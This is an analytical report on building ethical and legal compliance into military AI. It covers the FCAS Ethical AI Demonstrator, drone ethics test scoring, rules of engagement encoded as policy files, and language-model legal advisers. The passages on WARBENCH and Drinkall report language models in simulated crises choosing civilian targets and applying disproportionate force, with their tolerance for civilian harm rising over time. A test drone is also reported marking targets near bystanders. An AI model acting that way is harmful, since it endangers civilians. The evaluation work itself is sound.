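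Two of the teams have described their scoring. Arkin and colleagues, who worked with Lockheed Martin, score a system 0 if the proposed use would be illegal and 1 if it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers indicate improvements over that minimum, and letters indicate conduct beyond what the law requires, such as accepting disadvantages to reduce civilian harm. Their paper describes the method but reports no test results.

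Kitware and its partners published a test in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). They broke five principles, such as "responsible" and "traceable", into 135 observable behaviours, then sent a simulated drone to search for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 set-ups. The set-ups varied in factors such as concealment and the number and distance of civilians. The drone classified civilians, enemies and objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be.

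This finding bears on the question of conformity. The drone's listed conditions for engaging a target covered confidence, repeated sightings and consistent labels, but not bystanders. The drone could recognise civilians, but apparently no rule required it to act on that. A test of its recognition software alone would not have revealed the fault.

The scoring itself has an odd property. Each behaviour earns the difficulty of the set-up if the drone passes and nothing if it fails. A group of behaviours receives the lowest score among those passed, along with a "confidence", which is the share passed. In an example from the paper, three behaviours have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50:

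- Run 1, all passed: score 30, confidence 100%
- Run 2, the easiest failed: score 50, confidence about 67%
- Average: score 40, confidence about 83%

The drone would have scored 30 if it had passed everything in both runs. Failing the easiest task raised its score to 40 and lowered only the confidence. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, but a commander who looks only at the score would prefer the worse drone. The "ethical difficulty" also partly reflects bad weather, since their example for vehicle detection uses rain, fog, altitude and the time of day.

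They acknowledge that the breakdown into behaviours takes a lot of expert work, and that simulation can't measure some things, such as whether an off switch works reliably.

### Rules of engagement as data

Other researchers have put the rules into files that software reads during a mission. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes one for an assistant that helps to plan drone missions. The file forbids autonomous use of force, requires the assistant to pass target designations to a person, and requires a permanent record of every override. This resembles the sorting above, but it works only if the software recognises when it is designating a target. An assistant that lists the trucks as a "priority observation point" might never trigger the rule.

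Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, tested a working version with simulated drones and ground robots at a military checkpoint. A search function picks the three rules in a file that are most similar to each command. A language model writes a plan based on those rules, then judges the plan under different instructions. The team gave ten commands to each of four small models. The smallest, Gemma-2B, succeeded with all ten and took 4.17 seconds on average. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded with eight, or seven under a stricter count, and Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command designed to conflict with a rule.

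Ten commands is a very small test, since a model that fails one command in four still has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. The judge may also miss the same errors as the planner, because both are the same model, and a search for similar wording can leave out the relevant rule. A language model is also the wrong tool for some rules. One command, to send everything to the east gate, broke the rule that each gate must keep at least one drone or robot. A few lines of ordinary code can check that rule correctly every time.

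*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would turn rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into clauses that a machine can execute. A legal officer would review them, and a "legal interlock" would apply them before the system acts, in hardware where possible. Hardware is attractive for enforcing a forbidden zone because a chip is harder to bypass than a setting on a screen. The proposal is also meant to apply the commander's judgement to each engagement at the speed of the system. But the machine would be applying a judgement made earlier, about situations the commander had imagined, and if those didn't include the school bus, no one would have judged that case.

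### Language models as legal advisers

Another approach is to leave the rules in ordinary language and have an AI assess the strike. In an interview with Federal News Network, the West Point law professor Hitoshi Nasu and Alex Heit of the company VISIMO described such a project, funded by the US Air Force. Their software would review the slides and images that legal advisers receive before a strike, and a human would then make the decision. Heit gave the example of a Doctors Without Borders hospital that was bombed after a mistake with the coordinates. Software could catch that error without any legal understanding, by comparing the coordinates with a list of hospitals.

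*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on harder cases, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the instances where a legal constraint applied, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B in 31.0%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, which fits Koch's view that proportionality is the hardest rule. Attacks on protected sites came second, at 27%.

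To score proportionality, three experts in military law turned it into a checklist based on earlier cases. Three of the language models under test then applied it. The checklist makes the scoring repeatable, but the scores measure agreement with these three experts, and other lawyers might weigh the same case differently.

Li and colleagues also found that models that more frequently mentioned the relevant constraints complied with them more often. They concluded that most violations come from failing to notice a constraint. That is plausible, although larger models may be better at both mentioning constraints and complying with them. If the conclusion is right, software that reminds a planner of the clinic would prevent many errors without making any judgments itself.

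Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, let three older models act for states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The civilian harm they tolerated, measured with a simulated casualty value, rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models had not been adapted for military use, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. It is still worth testing whether newer models also tolerate more harm as a crisis goes on, which can't be measured with a single question about a single strike.

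Model size is a problem for an adviser on board a remote carrier. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a laptop and compressed them to save memory. With compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still needed 17 seconds per decision. A large model on the ground would do much better, but the carrier would lose access to it whenever jamming cut the link.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, object to testing the model by itself. They argue that turning context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds narrows commanders' judgement, and that a model with good benchmark results may behave very differently when people have only seconds to review its output. The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant cut the time for validating information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an army exercise, but Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time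 is not the same as improving accuracy. A more informative exercise would give the same strike proposals, containing planted errors, to two groups of legal advisers, one with the assistant and one without, and compare how many errors each group catches.

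## The Ethical AI Demonstrator and what explanations do for an operator, 2021–2023

A pilot or legal adviser who has seconds to review a machine's proposal can do little with a label alone. Explainable AI is a group of methods that try to help by showing which parts of the input a model's output depends on. In August 2021, Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the Munich company Data Machine Intelligence Solutions (DMI) to build a working simulation of the search for the launcher that includes such explanations, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021).

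The first idea, which the organisers presented that April, had been a web application in which the panel's members could try out a military AI. Under the contract, Fraunhofer FKIE had the more ambitious goal of laying the foundations for certifying FCAS and approving it ethically, and it planned to involve former fighter pilots.

### Four kinds of help

Koch designed the demonstrator around four kinds of help that a machine can give a commander. One is *cognitive* assistance, which merges data from sensors and observers into a picture of the situation. Another is *volitive* assistance, named after the will, which turns a person's decision into the long series of commands needed to move aircraft, point sensors and release weapons.

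Koch lists ways in which both can fail: corrupted data, objects that exist only in the software's picture, blind spots, enemies who take over a sensor, and people who trust the system blindly or refuse to use it. He therefore added two kinds of assistance as checks. *Reflective* assistance helps the commander question whether the picture is reliable and plausible. *Normative* assistance compares a planned action with the norms, which Koch limits to the rules of engagement for simplicity.

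Suppose the drone films a truck in the farmyard. Cognitive assistance marks it as a launcher. Reflective assistance shows that this label is based only on camera footage, because nobody has intercepted a radar signal. Normative assistance indicates that the farm lies inside a restricted zone. The operator decides to look again, and volitive assistance sends a second drone.

Koch wanted soldiers to weigh each recommendation themselves instead of confirming it because they trust the system. The two checks can only partly support this. If reflective assistance uses the same camera as the recogniser, a good decoy will deceive both. Koch also defines a good choice as one that matches the norms. But he writes in the same paper that responsible people must be willing to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other, and an assistant that compares actions with rules cannot help them in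 those cases.

### What the team built

Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023), who worked for the three organisations, described the result in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, a short paper for a Lisbon conference on explainable AI. The user logs in to a website and plays a video from the searching drone. The synthetic 4K video comes from Airbus's pilot-training environment, where a simulated aircraft with a camera pod observes scripted traffic on the ground.

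Airbus's recogniser, CeMoreDeep, processes this video in two stages. A convolutional neural network turns a patch of the image into a list of numbers that describe its shapes and textures. A support vector machine then sorts these lists into classes. During training, it places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A second Airbus program steadies the vehicles' tracks and converts their positions into latitude and longitude for a map.

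A support vector machine by itself outputs an example's distance from the decision boundary, so engineers have to convert that distance before displaying a percentage such as the 83% in the October 2021 mock-up.

The paper's screenshot shows four objects that the software has marked as air-defence systems. A list on the left gives the vehicle type, and a heatmap on the right shows which parts of the selected vehicle mattered for the detection. Three buttons below the video let the user confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation. The interface also records the user's reactions.

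Koch's plan of 2022 went well beyond this. He did not sort the functions of the confirmation dialogue, the window in which an operator checks a proposed target, under his four headings, but they fit roughly as follows:

| Kind of help | Planned | Documented in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Highlighted objects with type and certainty, and an enlarged image on request | Marked objects with their type |
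| Volitive | Control of several sensors on the remote carrier | Three buttons that record a decision |
| Reflective | Highlighted features, the sensor that decided the classification, and a confidence level for each sensor | A heatmap for the camera image |
| Normative | A check of the simpler rules of engagement | Nothing |

The paper therefore documents half of the design at most. The user watches a recording, so "investigate" cannot turn the camera or bring in a second drone, and the user never learns what a closer look would have shown. The team may have built more than it described. Koch and Grohs list a version 1.0, which the panel discussed in October 2022, and a version 2.0 from March 2023, but do not explain how they differ.

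Koch had also noticed that in the planned dialogue only the AI designated objects for the operator to check, which he thought people might consider critical or even unethical. He wanted to examine manual designation as well. An operator who spots a launcher that the software has missed needs a way to mark it, but Osswald and colleagues describe only decisions about the software's own detections.

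The demonstrator's three buttons also do not include the veto that Airbus planned for fast-moving situations, so a user could not see what happens to a proposal when nobody presses a button.

### How the heatmap comes about

FKIE's researchers had to explain a recogniser that Airbus supplied as a black box. They could give it images and read its answers but could not inspect the calculations in between. This rules out methods that trace a result back through the layers of a network, and leaves those that change the input to see how the output changes. Osswald and colleagues name SHAP and Ablation-CAM as alternatives, although Ablation-CAM normally needs access to a layer inside the network.

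The obstacle to looking inside the recogniser was hardly technical, since Airbus owned it, had commissioned the demonstrator and employed three of the paper's seven authors. An explanation that doesn't draw on the software's internal workings may be enough for a demonstration, but an authority that has to certify the software would probably want to examine them.

The team chose LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It approximates the complicated recogniser with a very simple model that needs to be accurate only for images close to the one on the screen. For a detected truck, the method works like this:

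1. Divide the image into segments, such as the radar, the cannons and the background.
2. Grey out a random selection of segments, and repeat this to produce many variants of the image.
3. Run the recogniser on every variant and note its score for "launcher".
4. Give each variant a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model that assigns one number to each segment and adds up the numbers of the visible ones.
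6. Colour each segment according to its number.

In mathematical form, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

Here *x* is the original image, *f* is the recogniser, and *z* ranges over the variants. The weight πₓ(z) measures how similar a variant is to the original. L is the weighted error of the simple model, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the use of too many segments.

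An invented case with three segments and five variants is small enough to check by hand. It leaves out the penalty.

| Variant | Weight | Recogniser's score | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 1 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Radar hidden | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Cannons hidden | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Background hidden | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Radar and cannons hidden | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

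The simple model with the smallest weighted error, 0.0009, starts at 0.26 and adds 0.37 if the radar is visible, 0.17 for the cannons and 0.02 for the background. With everything visible, this gives 0.26 + 0.37 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.82. The largest deviation is in the last row, which counts least because that variant looks least like the original. On the heatmap, the radar would be bright, the cannons fainter and the background almost colourless.

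### What a heatmap cannot show

A slide for the panel's April 2021 meeting, published by the FCAS Forum, included the question of why anyone needs explainable AI if deep learning is almost perfect. The answer on the slide was another question, whether the most significant features cause the result or merely correlate with it. LIME can help with this. If the background had received 0.37 and the radar 0.02, the operator would know that the software was relying on the farmyard, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow, and would have a good reason to reject the label. Engineers can probably benefit even more, because they have time to study hundreds of heatmaps before the aircraft flies.

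But a heatmap explains the software's score and does not show whether the detection is right. If the recogniser mistakes the folded mast of a drilling truck for cannons, the heatmap highlights the mast as it would real cannons. A hurried operator can mistake this for confirmation. A decoy with a convincing radar will produce much the same heatmap as a launcher, and a launcher that the software has overlooked gets no heatmap.

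A heatmap also cannot show whether the target is lawful. In the example, the background adds only 0.02 to the score, so the display leaves it almost blank. But the farmhouse is in the background, and whether a family is inside matters more for proportionality than the shape of the radar. By drawing the operator's eye to the truck, the display may make the house easier to overlook.

Speed is a further problem. If LIME needs 500 variants and the recogniser takes 10 milliseconds for each (the figures are invented), one heatmap takes five seconds, which may be all the time a pilot has for the whole decision. A website that plays a recorded video can avoid the delay by computing the heatmaps beforehand, but an aircraft over unfamiliar ground cannot. Because LIME chooses the variants at random, two runs on the same image can also produce somewhat different heatmaps. Testers would have to measure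 how often the brightest segment changes.

### Soldiers and labels

Osswald and colleagues added the explanation to keep the operator "with meaningful control in the loop". Whether it does so is an empirical question. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, can lead an operator to confirm a construction truck as a launcher because the software labels it one, or to overlook a launcher because the software has not marked it. To support meaningful control, an explanation would have to make such mistakes less frequent.

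Experiments with soldiers have mostly tested labels and advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew more. This is a problem for a demonstrator because a single session gives newcomers only a little knowledge.

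In the later experiment at West Point, Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and that training can reduce this bias. They also warned that armed forces can cause over-reliance even in individuals without the bias, if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A better display would do little to prevent this kind of over-reliance.

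*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the demonstrator's task. In 2024, the researchers showed trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy videos of a person who approached friendly troops and then produced an object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. Each participant watched 12 videos of about 20 seconds and had to shoot or hold fire. Some videos had a correct text label of the kind that recognition software produces, some had a wrong one and some had none. After the labels made no difference in the first round, the researchers darkened and blurred the videos for a second group.

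| Label | Correct decisions, clear video (54 participants) | Correct decisions, blurred video (27 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. The object mattered far more, at least in the first series, where the camera had an unusual shape. When a person in military clothing carried the camera under a wrong label, the modelled probability that a participant would correctly hold fire was only 32% in clear video and 20% in blurred video. Participants were confident in their decisions whether or not those decisions were right.

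The study's design limits how much this result can reassure anyone who fears that soldiers will simply obey an AI. Half the labels were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible, and many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. An air force would only buy a recogniser that is right much more often, and operators would have learned to rely on it by the time it made one of its rare mistakes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that participants had ample time and could usually see the object for themselves, whereas FCAS would use recognition software because people cannot find the launchers unaided.

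The second round was also small. In one set of conditions, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 87% with a wrong label to 70% with no label, but even this difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment may have missed considerable effects. In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, the researchers concluded that people may not always give weight to a decision aid's output, and that it is necessary to find out when they do.

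### Explanations in civilian experiments

Evidence on explanations comes mainly from civilian tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, gave people visual puzzles and an AI's answer. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the predicted probability. Seeing the answer improved accuracy, but there was no statistical evidence that any of the additions improved it further.

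When the AI was wrong, participants given written explanations reached the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those shown the probability. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The published statistics imply roughly 80 participants across the four groups, so the experiment cannot establish which addition is best, but all the groups found it hard to recover from the AI's mistakes. Participants rated the heatmaps lowest for understanding, at 3.52, compared with 4.10 for written explanations and 4.21 for probabilities.

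*Engaging with AI* (2025) likewise found that written and visual explanations did not significantly improve reliance, but that displaying confidence levels did. This supports Koch's plan to show a confidence level for each sensor, provided the levels are accurate, though the puzzle experiment is less encouraging.

Other researchers have found that explanations increase over-reliance. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) summarises one theory, that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality and do not analyse its content. Another theory is that people study an explanation only if the benefit seems worth the effort. On either theory, a heatmap is poorly suited to a pilot with four seconds and better suited to a specialist on the ground with 90 seconds.

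Pilots may still show less automation bias than the participants in many of these experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Where experts did show bias in their own work, the evidence was much weaker.

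These results give no good reason to believe that adding a heatmap gives an operator meaningful control, but they also do not show that it would harm trained pilots. Finding out would require a trial with trained pilots doing this task under time pressure.

### The missing trial

Osswald and colleagues report no user trial, although the idea had come up. At the October 2021 meeting of the FCAS Forum, someone said that an operator should judge whether the tool reduces the error rate or creates new errors, and Koch planned to have users search with and without AI support. The interface recorded reactions, so the team may have collected useful data. But neither the minutes of October 2022 and March 2023 nor the slides on the demonstrator's status contain any results.

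Koch's comparison would not have been enough to test the explanations, because any improvement in operators' performance with the AI could have come entirely from the labels, as it did in the puzzle experiment. A trial needs at least three groups: one without AI, one with labels only, and one with labels and heatmaps.

It also needs a measure that separates useful trust from blind trust. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of displays that warn drone operators of cyber attacks, records each person's decision before and after they see the interface. It then uses two measures of appropriate reliance:

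- Reliance on the AI is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- Self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Imagine that operators judge 70 vehicles and then see the software's labels. The software is right about the 50 they misjudged and wrong about the 20 they judged correctly. With labels only, the operators switch to the software's answer in 30 of the 50 cases (60%) and keep their own in 14 of the 20 (70%). With heatmaps as well, they switch in 40 of the 50 (80%) but keep their own answer in only 8 of the 20 (40%). The heatmaps correct ten more mistakes and introduce six more, so average accuracy rises. But if the software's 20 errors are all construction trucks that it labels as launchers, operators with heatmaps confirm six more construction trucks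 as targets, and a report that gave only the average would show an improvement without showing those errors.

In March 2023, Koch and Grohs proposed an extension called ACCUED, the Aerial Combat Cloud User Experience Demonstrator. It would have been part of a prototyping laboratory for FCAS and gathered feedback from the German air force. That feedback might have supplied the missing evidence. Fraunhofer's *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* describes later research that builds on earlier work on air combat systems and still aims for ethical and legal compliance by design. It mentions neither the demonstrator nor ACCUED, and nobody appears to have published results from the extension.

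### Teaching, debate or requirements

The partners intended the demonstrator to familiarise users with AI, stimulate discussion of the ethics, and help derive requirements for FCAS.

Koch hoped that the demonstrator could become a teaching simulator in which soldiers practise responsible targeting under realistic stress. A website with a recorded video can show newcomers what a detection looks like and how it feels to be asked for a decision. But the paper describes no time limit, no other tasks and no feedback on whether a decision was right. Feedback is probably the most important omission, given how confident the Australian participants were when they were wrong. Without it, a user who mistakenly confirms a construction truck practises the error without learning that it was one.

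The demonstrator contributed most to debate. Even as a mock-up, it led the panel to argue about percentages, deadlines and the difference between a launcher and a lawful target, which the general questionnaire had not done. Critics of FCAS could examine a specific screen instead of a promise of human control. The FCAS Forum invited members of the German parliament to its March 2023 meeting, where the demonstrator was on the agenda. Users had to log in to the demonstrator, so the debate was still more among specialists and politicians than among the public.

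According to the FCAS Forum, the presentation in October 2022 drew a comparison with medical triage, where people make life-and-death decisions with AI on a legal basis. But medicine has an established practice of testing a tool on its users and patients before relying on it, and the demonstrator had no equivalent.

The record is weakest on requirements, which is the purpose closest to ethics by design. The FCAS Forum's published minutes for March 2023 contain no list of ethical requirements for the engineers. They repeat open questions from the previous October, such as whether an AI must understand a rule or only conform to it.

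A later FKIE project shows what requirements derived from the demonstrator might have looked like. Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS* lists requirements for an interface with which the German armed forces would control uncrewed systems, such as automating most navigation while leaving the payload and its effects to a human, and signalling critical conditions by both sound and sight. These requirements still lack thresholds, but an engineer can start work on them. The demonstrator raised similar questions without a documented procedure for turning the answers into requirements. Koch and Grohs seem to have been aware of this, because their slide describes the demonstrator as a "value elicitation process" with a question mark.

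## Value-based engineering: from stated values to traceable requirements, 2021–2026

Koch and Grohs's slide uses the term "value elicitation", which is one step of value-based engineering. In this method, a team identifies the values a planned system affects, turns them into requirements and records how each requirement follows from a value. The method could have supplied the procedure that the demonstrator lacked.

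The method is related to two older approaches. One is value-sensitive design, which the American information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s. It makes values such as privacy part of the designer's job. A team investigates what a value means in the specific case, what the people concerned want, and which technical features support or undermine that value. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) credit the approach with more than 200 case studies but object that it never gave companies a process they could follow consistently.

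In 2013, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed organising the results in a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. For the housing of laying hens, animal welfare is a value, enough living space is a norm, and a minimum floor area per hen is a requirement. Each level makes the one above it more specific and exists for its sake, so an engineer can ask what any requirement is for. Moving from values to requirements takes judgement, because nobody can calculate a minimum floor area from the concept of animal welfare.

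### The standard, step by step

Sarah Spiekermann, the Vienna professor who had warned the FCAS panel about principles made for the press, vice-chaired the group that turned value-based engineering into a voluntary standard for companies. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published it as IEEE 7000 in September 2021. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it a year later as *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), Part 7000 of a series on life cycle management.

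A team starts with the concept of operations, which describes what the system will do, where, for whom and with which other systems. From this, the team identifies the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, including people who never use it and people who oppose it. A "value lead" trained in both ethics and engineering guides the discussions.

The stakeholders then look for values with the help of three ethical theories:

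- *Utilitarianism:* Which human, social, economic or other values would the system promote or harm if people used it on a large scale?
- *Virtue ethics:* What would its large-scale use do to the character of the people it affects in the long run?
- *Duty ethics:* Which principles does the system touch that the team members consider important enough to preserve in society?

Where the local culture has a further ethical tradition, the team can add a question from it.

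Spiekermann and Winkler don't want teams to start with a ready-made list of values. They describe two groups of students who analysed a system for tracking elderly customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main issue. The other had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, and named helpfulness. Because the groups differed in both the list and the visit, the exercise can't show which led to the different answers. It still illustrates a risk of questionnaires such as ALTAI, which start from seven fixed requirements.

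Next, the team groups the answers. A *core value* such as privacy is worth having for its own sake, and *value qualities* such as informed consent are the forms it takes in this system. Because stakeholders usually mention only some of the qualities, the team adds the missing ones from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation treats people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking. They also consider the law, so they can't rank privacy last just because the customers in the shop cared more about quick service.

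Each pair of a core value and a quality leads to an "ethical value requirement", preferably with a testable threshold. Some of these requirements are organisational. A shop whose app has a help button, for instance, needs enough staff to answer the calls.

For each technical requirement, the team lists threats that could prevent the system from meeting it and designs a control against each threat. A control is an ordinary system requirement. If a critical value such as health is at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do. The team records all the links, from core value to control, in a numbered *value register*, where an auditor can look up why a feature exists.

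The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard covers only the process and gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms. A team could use it to set a limit on false alarms, but not to build software that stays within that limit.

### How it reached FCAS

Koch and Grohs list a workshop with Spiekermann in February 2021, seven months before the standard came out. According to the FCAS Forum, the organisers told the panel that April that they had examined the standard with its developers and that it could serve as a reference framework. In March 2023, Spiekermann gave a three-day "Intensive Pioneer Training" in the method.

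At the meeting on 31 March 2023, a speaker told the panel that the standard's developers had first conceived it for non-military uses and that it might not fully apply to FCAS. The FCAS Forum's minutes record that the speaker gave reasons, but not what they were. Some are easy to guess from the method's ten principles, which Koch showed that day. Koch's *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* includes the principle that organisations should avoid partners and services they can neither control nor inspect. In FCAS, three states and several competing companies were to supply parts of one combat cloud, and a German team could hardly expect to inspect a French competitor's recognition software. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) had already named responsibility in service networks that are hard to control as a challenge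 for the method.

Another principle is to publish the values that a system serves and keep a register for auditors. An air force can publish "we protect civilians", but not how many seconds a carrier will continue an attack without contact, because the enemy would then know how long to jam the link. Auditors with a security clearance could read the full register, but the public would have to trust them.

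The hardest principle to transfer is open and honest cooperation with everyone the system affects. The shop's tracking app may harm a customer by accident, but a weapon harms some of its stakeholders on purpose. Those it affects most are the enemy staff in the two trucks. The design team can't invite them to a workshop, and treating their wish not to be attacked as a requirement would rule out the weapon altogether. Still, humanitarian law forbids attacking them once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so the team has to represent at least these claims.

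The villagers have much stronger claims and are just as absent, since nobody in the 2020s knows which village will be affected. A team could invite people who have lived through air strikes, surgeons who have treated the wounded, or the Red Cross. They would be substitutes chosen by the manufacturer, but they would probably still notice things that pilots and engineers don't, such as where families go when they hear an aircraft.

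The question about large-scale use fits weapons rather well, because it makes the team imagine that the other side has the same system. Koch's slides sort the theories differently, assigning utilitarian values to technology, virtues to people and duties to law. A team that followed this literally would ask only about the recognition software's useful and harmful effects, and might never ask whether it makes pilots careless.

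### Ten officers and an uncrewed tank

One team applied the standard to a German weapon on paper. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have a leadership philosophy called *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership". Under it, soldiers are citizens in uniform who must judge for themselves whether an order is legal and moral. For *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) interviewed ten officers in 2022 about how this philosophy fits with AI, a sample they describe as non-representative.

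Yvonne Hofstetter also runs 21strategies, a company that develops AI for defence, and was the value lead of GhostPlay, a Bundeswehr-funded project on AI for fast military decisions. The guiding question of the interviews was a request for help in creating a "morally good Smart Comrade" that the Bundeswehr would willingly use and that would establish technological leadership, so it presupposed that the AI would exist. All ten officers supported the use of AI, which is not surprising given the question.

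The officers' conditions were realistic training, standards for how often the AI may be wrong, and the freedom to decide whether to use it. They agreed that only the military leader who uses the AI is responsible for it. One thought a programmer could not answer for software written five years earlier. That view is narrower than the tracing condition, under which a designer can also be the responsible person. Another officer said that even if an AI's decision led to fewer deaths among their own soldiers, the relatives of the dead would have nobody to talk to about it. A general expected others to question the idea of ethics and say, "Ethical is when we win and they lose."

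From the interviews, Hofstetter and Verbovszky took human dignity as a core value. Its qualities included mercy, the duty to assist, the ability to discriminate between targets, the ability to make decisions, and the protection of one's own tank crews. They then imagined turning the Gepard, a retired anti-aircraft tank with a crew of three, into an uncrewed "Smart Gepard". In their example, a stakeholder might demand that a human authorise fire, and this could lead to three requirements:

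- The AI shows how probable it is that the target is a legitimate adversary, for example 98.9%.
- A countdown shows how many seconds remain in which firing would be useful.
- The operator hands the engagement over to the AI by pressing a button.

One threat is that the countdown works only on familiar data. To control this threat, the developers might have to test the countdown on data they had not used before and publish that data with the system.

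The example shows how a value can lead to a feature that engineers can build, but also that the value leaves much of the design open. Dignity supports removing the crew, because this protects them, and it also supports keeping a human in the decision. None of the three requirements specifies how accurate the 98.9% figure must be, or that the operator must be shown who else is near the target. The countdown may push the operator to press the button before time runs out. The team could have noticed this if it had applied the virtue question to the countdown as well as to the tank.

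Hofstetter and Verbovszky think the standard applies fully to defence, although they report that a vote on this among members of the standards body was very close. Their main argument comes from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of context. If he is right, dignity matters as much in war as in a fashion shop, but this doesn't help a manufacturer open its partners' software or consult the villagers.

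### A second use case: the carrier loses its link

Neither the minutes nor the slides from the FCAS Forum's March 2023 meeting contain a full chain from a value to a test. The following chain is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

The enemy jams the data link after the pilot has confirmed a strike on two trucks. The missile is due to launch 52 seconds after the confirmation and hit eight seconds later, and nobody can recall it once it is in the air. The staff in the trucks are directing missiles at a camp of the pilot's own army. If the carrier breaks off, the next aircraft needs 15 minutes to get there. On average, one civilian vehicle drives up to the trucks every ten minutes.

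The team applies the three questions to this situation. For the utilitarian question, it finds that villagers may die if the carrier attacks after the scene has changed, but that if jamming stops every strike, the enemy will always jam and soldiers in the camp will die. For the virtue question, it finds that pilots may confirm early and stop watching if they know that the carrier will complete the attack alone. For the duty question, it wants to preserve the principle that somebody can call off an attack for as long as possible. The team derives two conflicting core values from these answers, protecting civilians and protecting one's own soldiers.

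The conflict centres on *T*, the longest permitted time, in seconds, between the pilot's last chance to call off the strike and the impact. If the link is equally likely to fail at any moment of the final minute, the share of interrupted strikes that still go ahead is *T*/60. The chance that a vehicle drives up during a gap of length *T* is 1 − e^(−*T*/600).

| Longest permitted gap *T* | Interrupted strikes that go ahead | Chance that a vehicle drives up unseen |
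|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds (never release without a link) | 13% | 1.3% |
| 20 seconds | 33% | 3.3% |
| 40 seconds | 67% | 6.4% |
| 60 seconds (never break off) | 100% | 9.5% |

Ranking the values doesn't settle what *T* should be. If protecting civilians always comes first, *T* is 8, and a cheap jammer protects the trucks almost completely. If protecting the soldiers always comes first, *T* is 60. Spiekermann and Winkler don't want teams to trade core values off against each other, but choosing any figure between 8 and 60 means doing so. The team might as well state the trade-off and let a commander or the ministry use the table to choose the figure.

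A better design can ease the conflict before anyone has to choose. Suppose the carrier's software compares the live image with the one the pilot confirmed, and blocks the release if a vehicle has arrived. If it catches 90% of arrivals before release and *T* is 40 seconds, the effective unseen time is a tenth of the first 32 seconds plus the whole eight-second flight, or 11.2 seconds. The chance of an unseen vehicle falls from 6.4% to 1 − e^(−11.2/600), or about 1.8%. That is close to the figure for never releasing without a link, but about two-thirds of the interrupted strikes can still go ahead.

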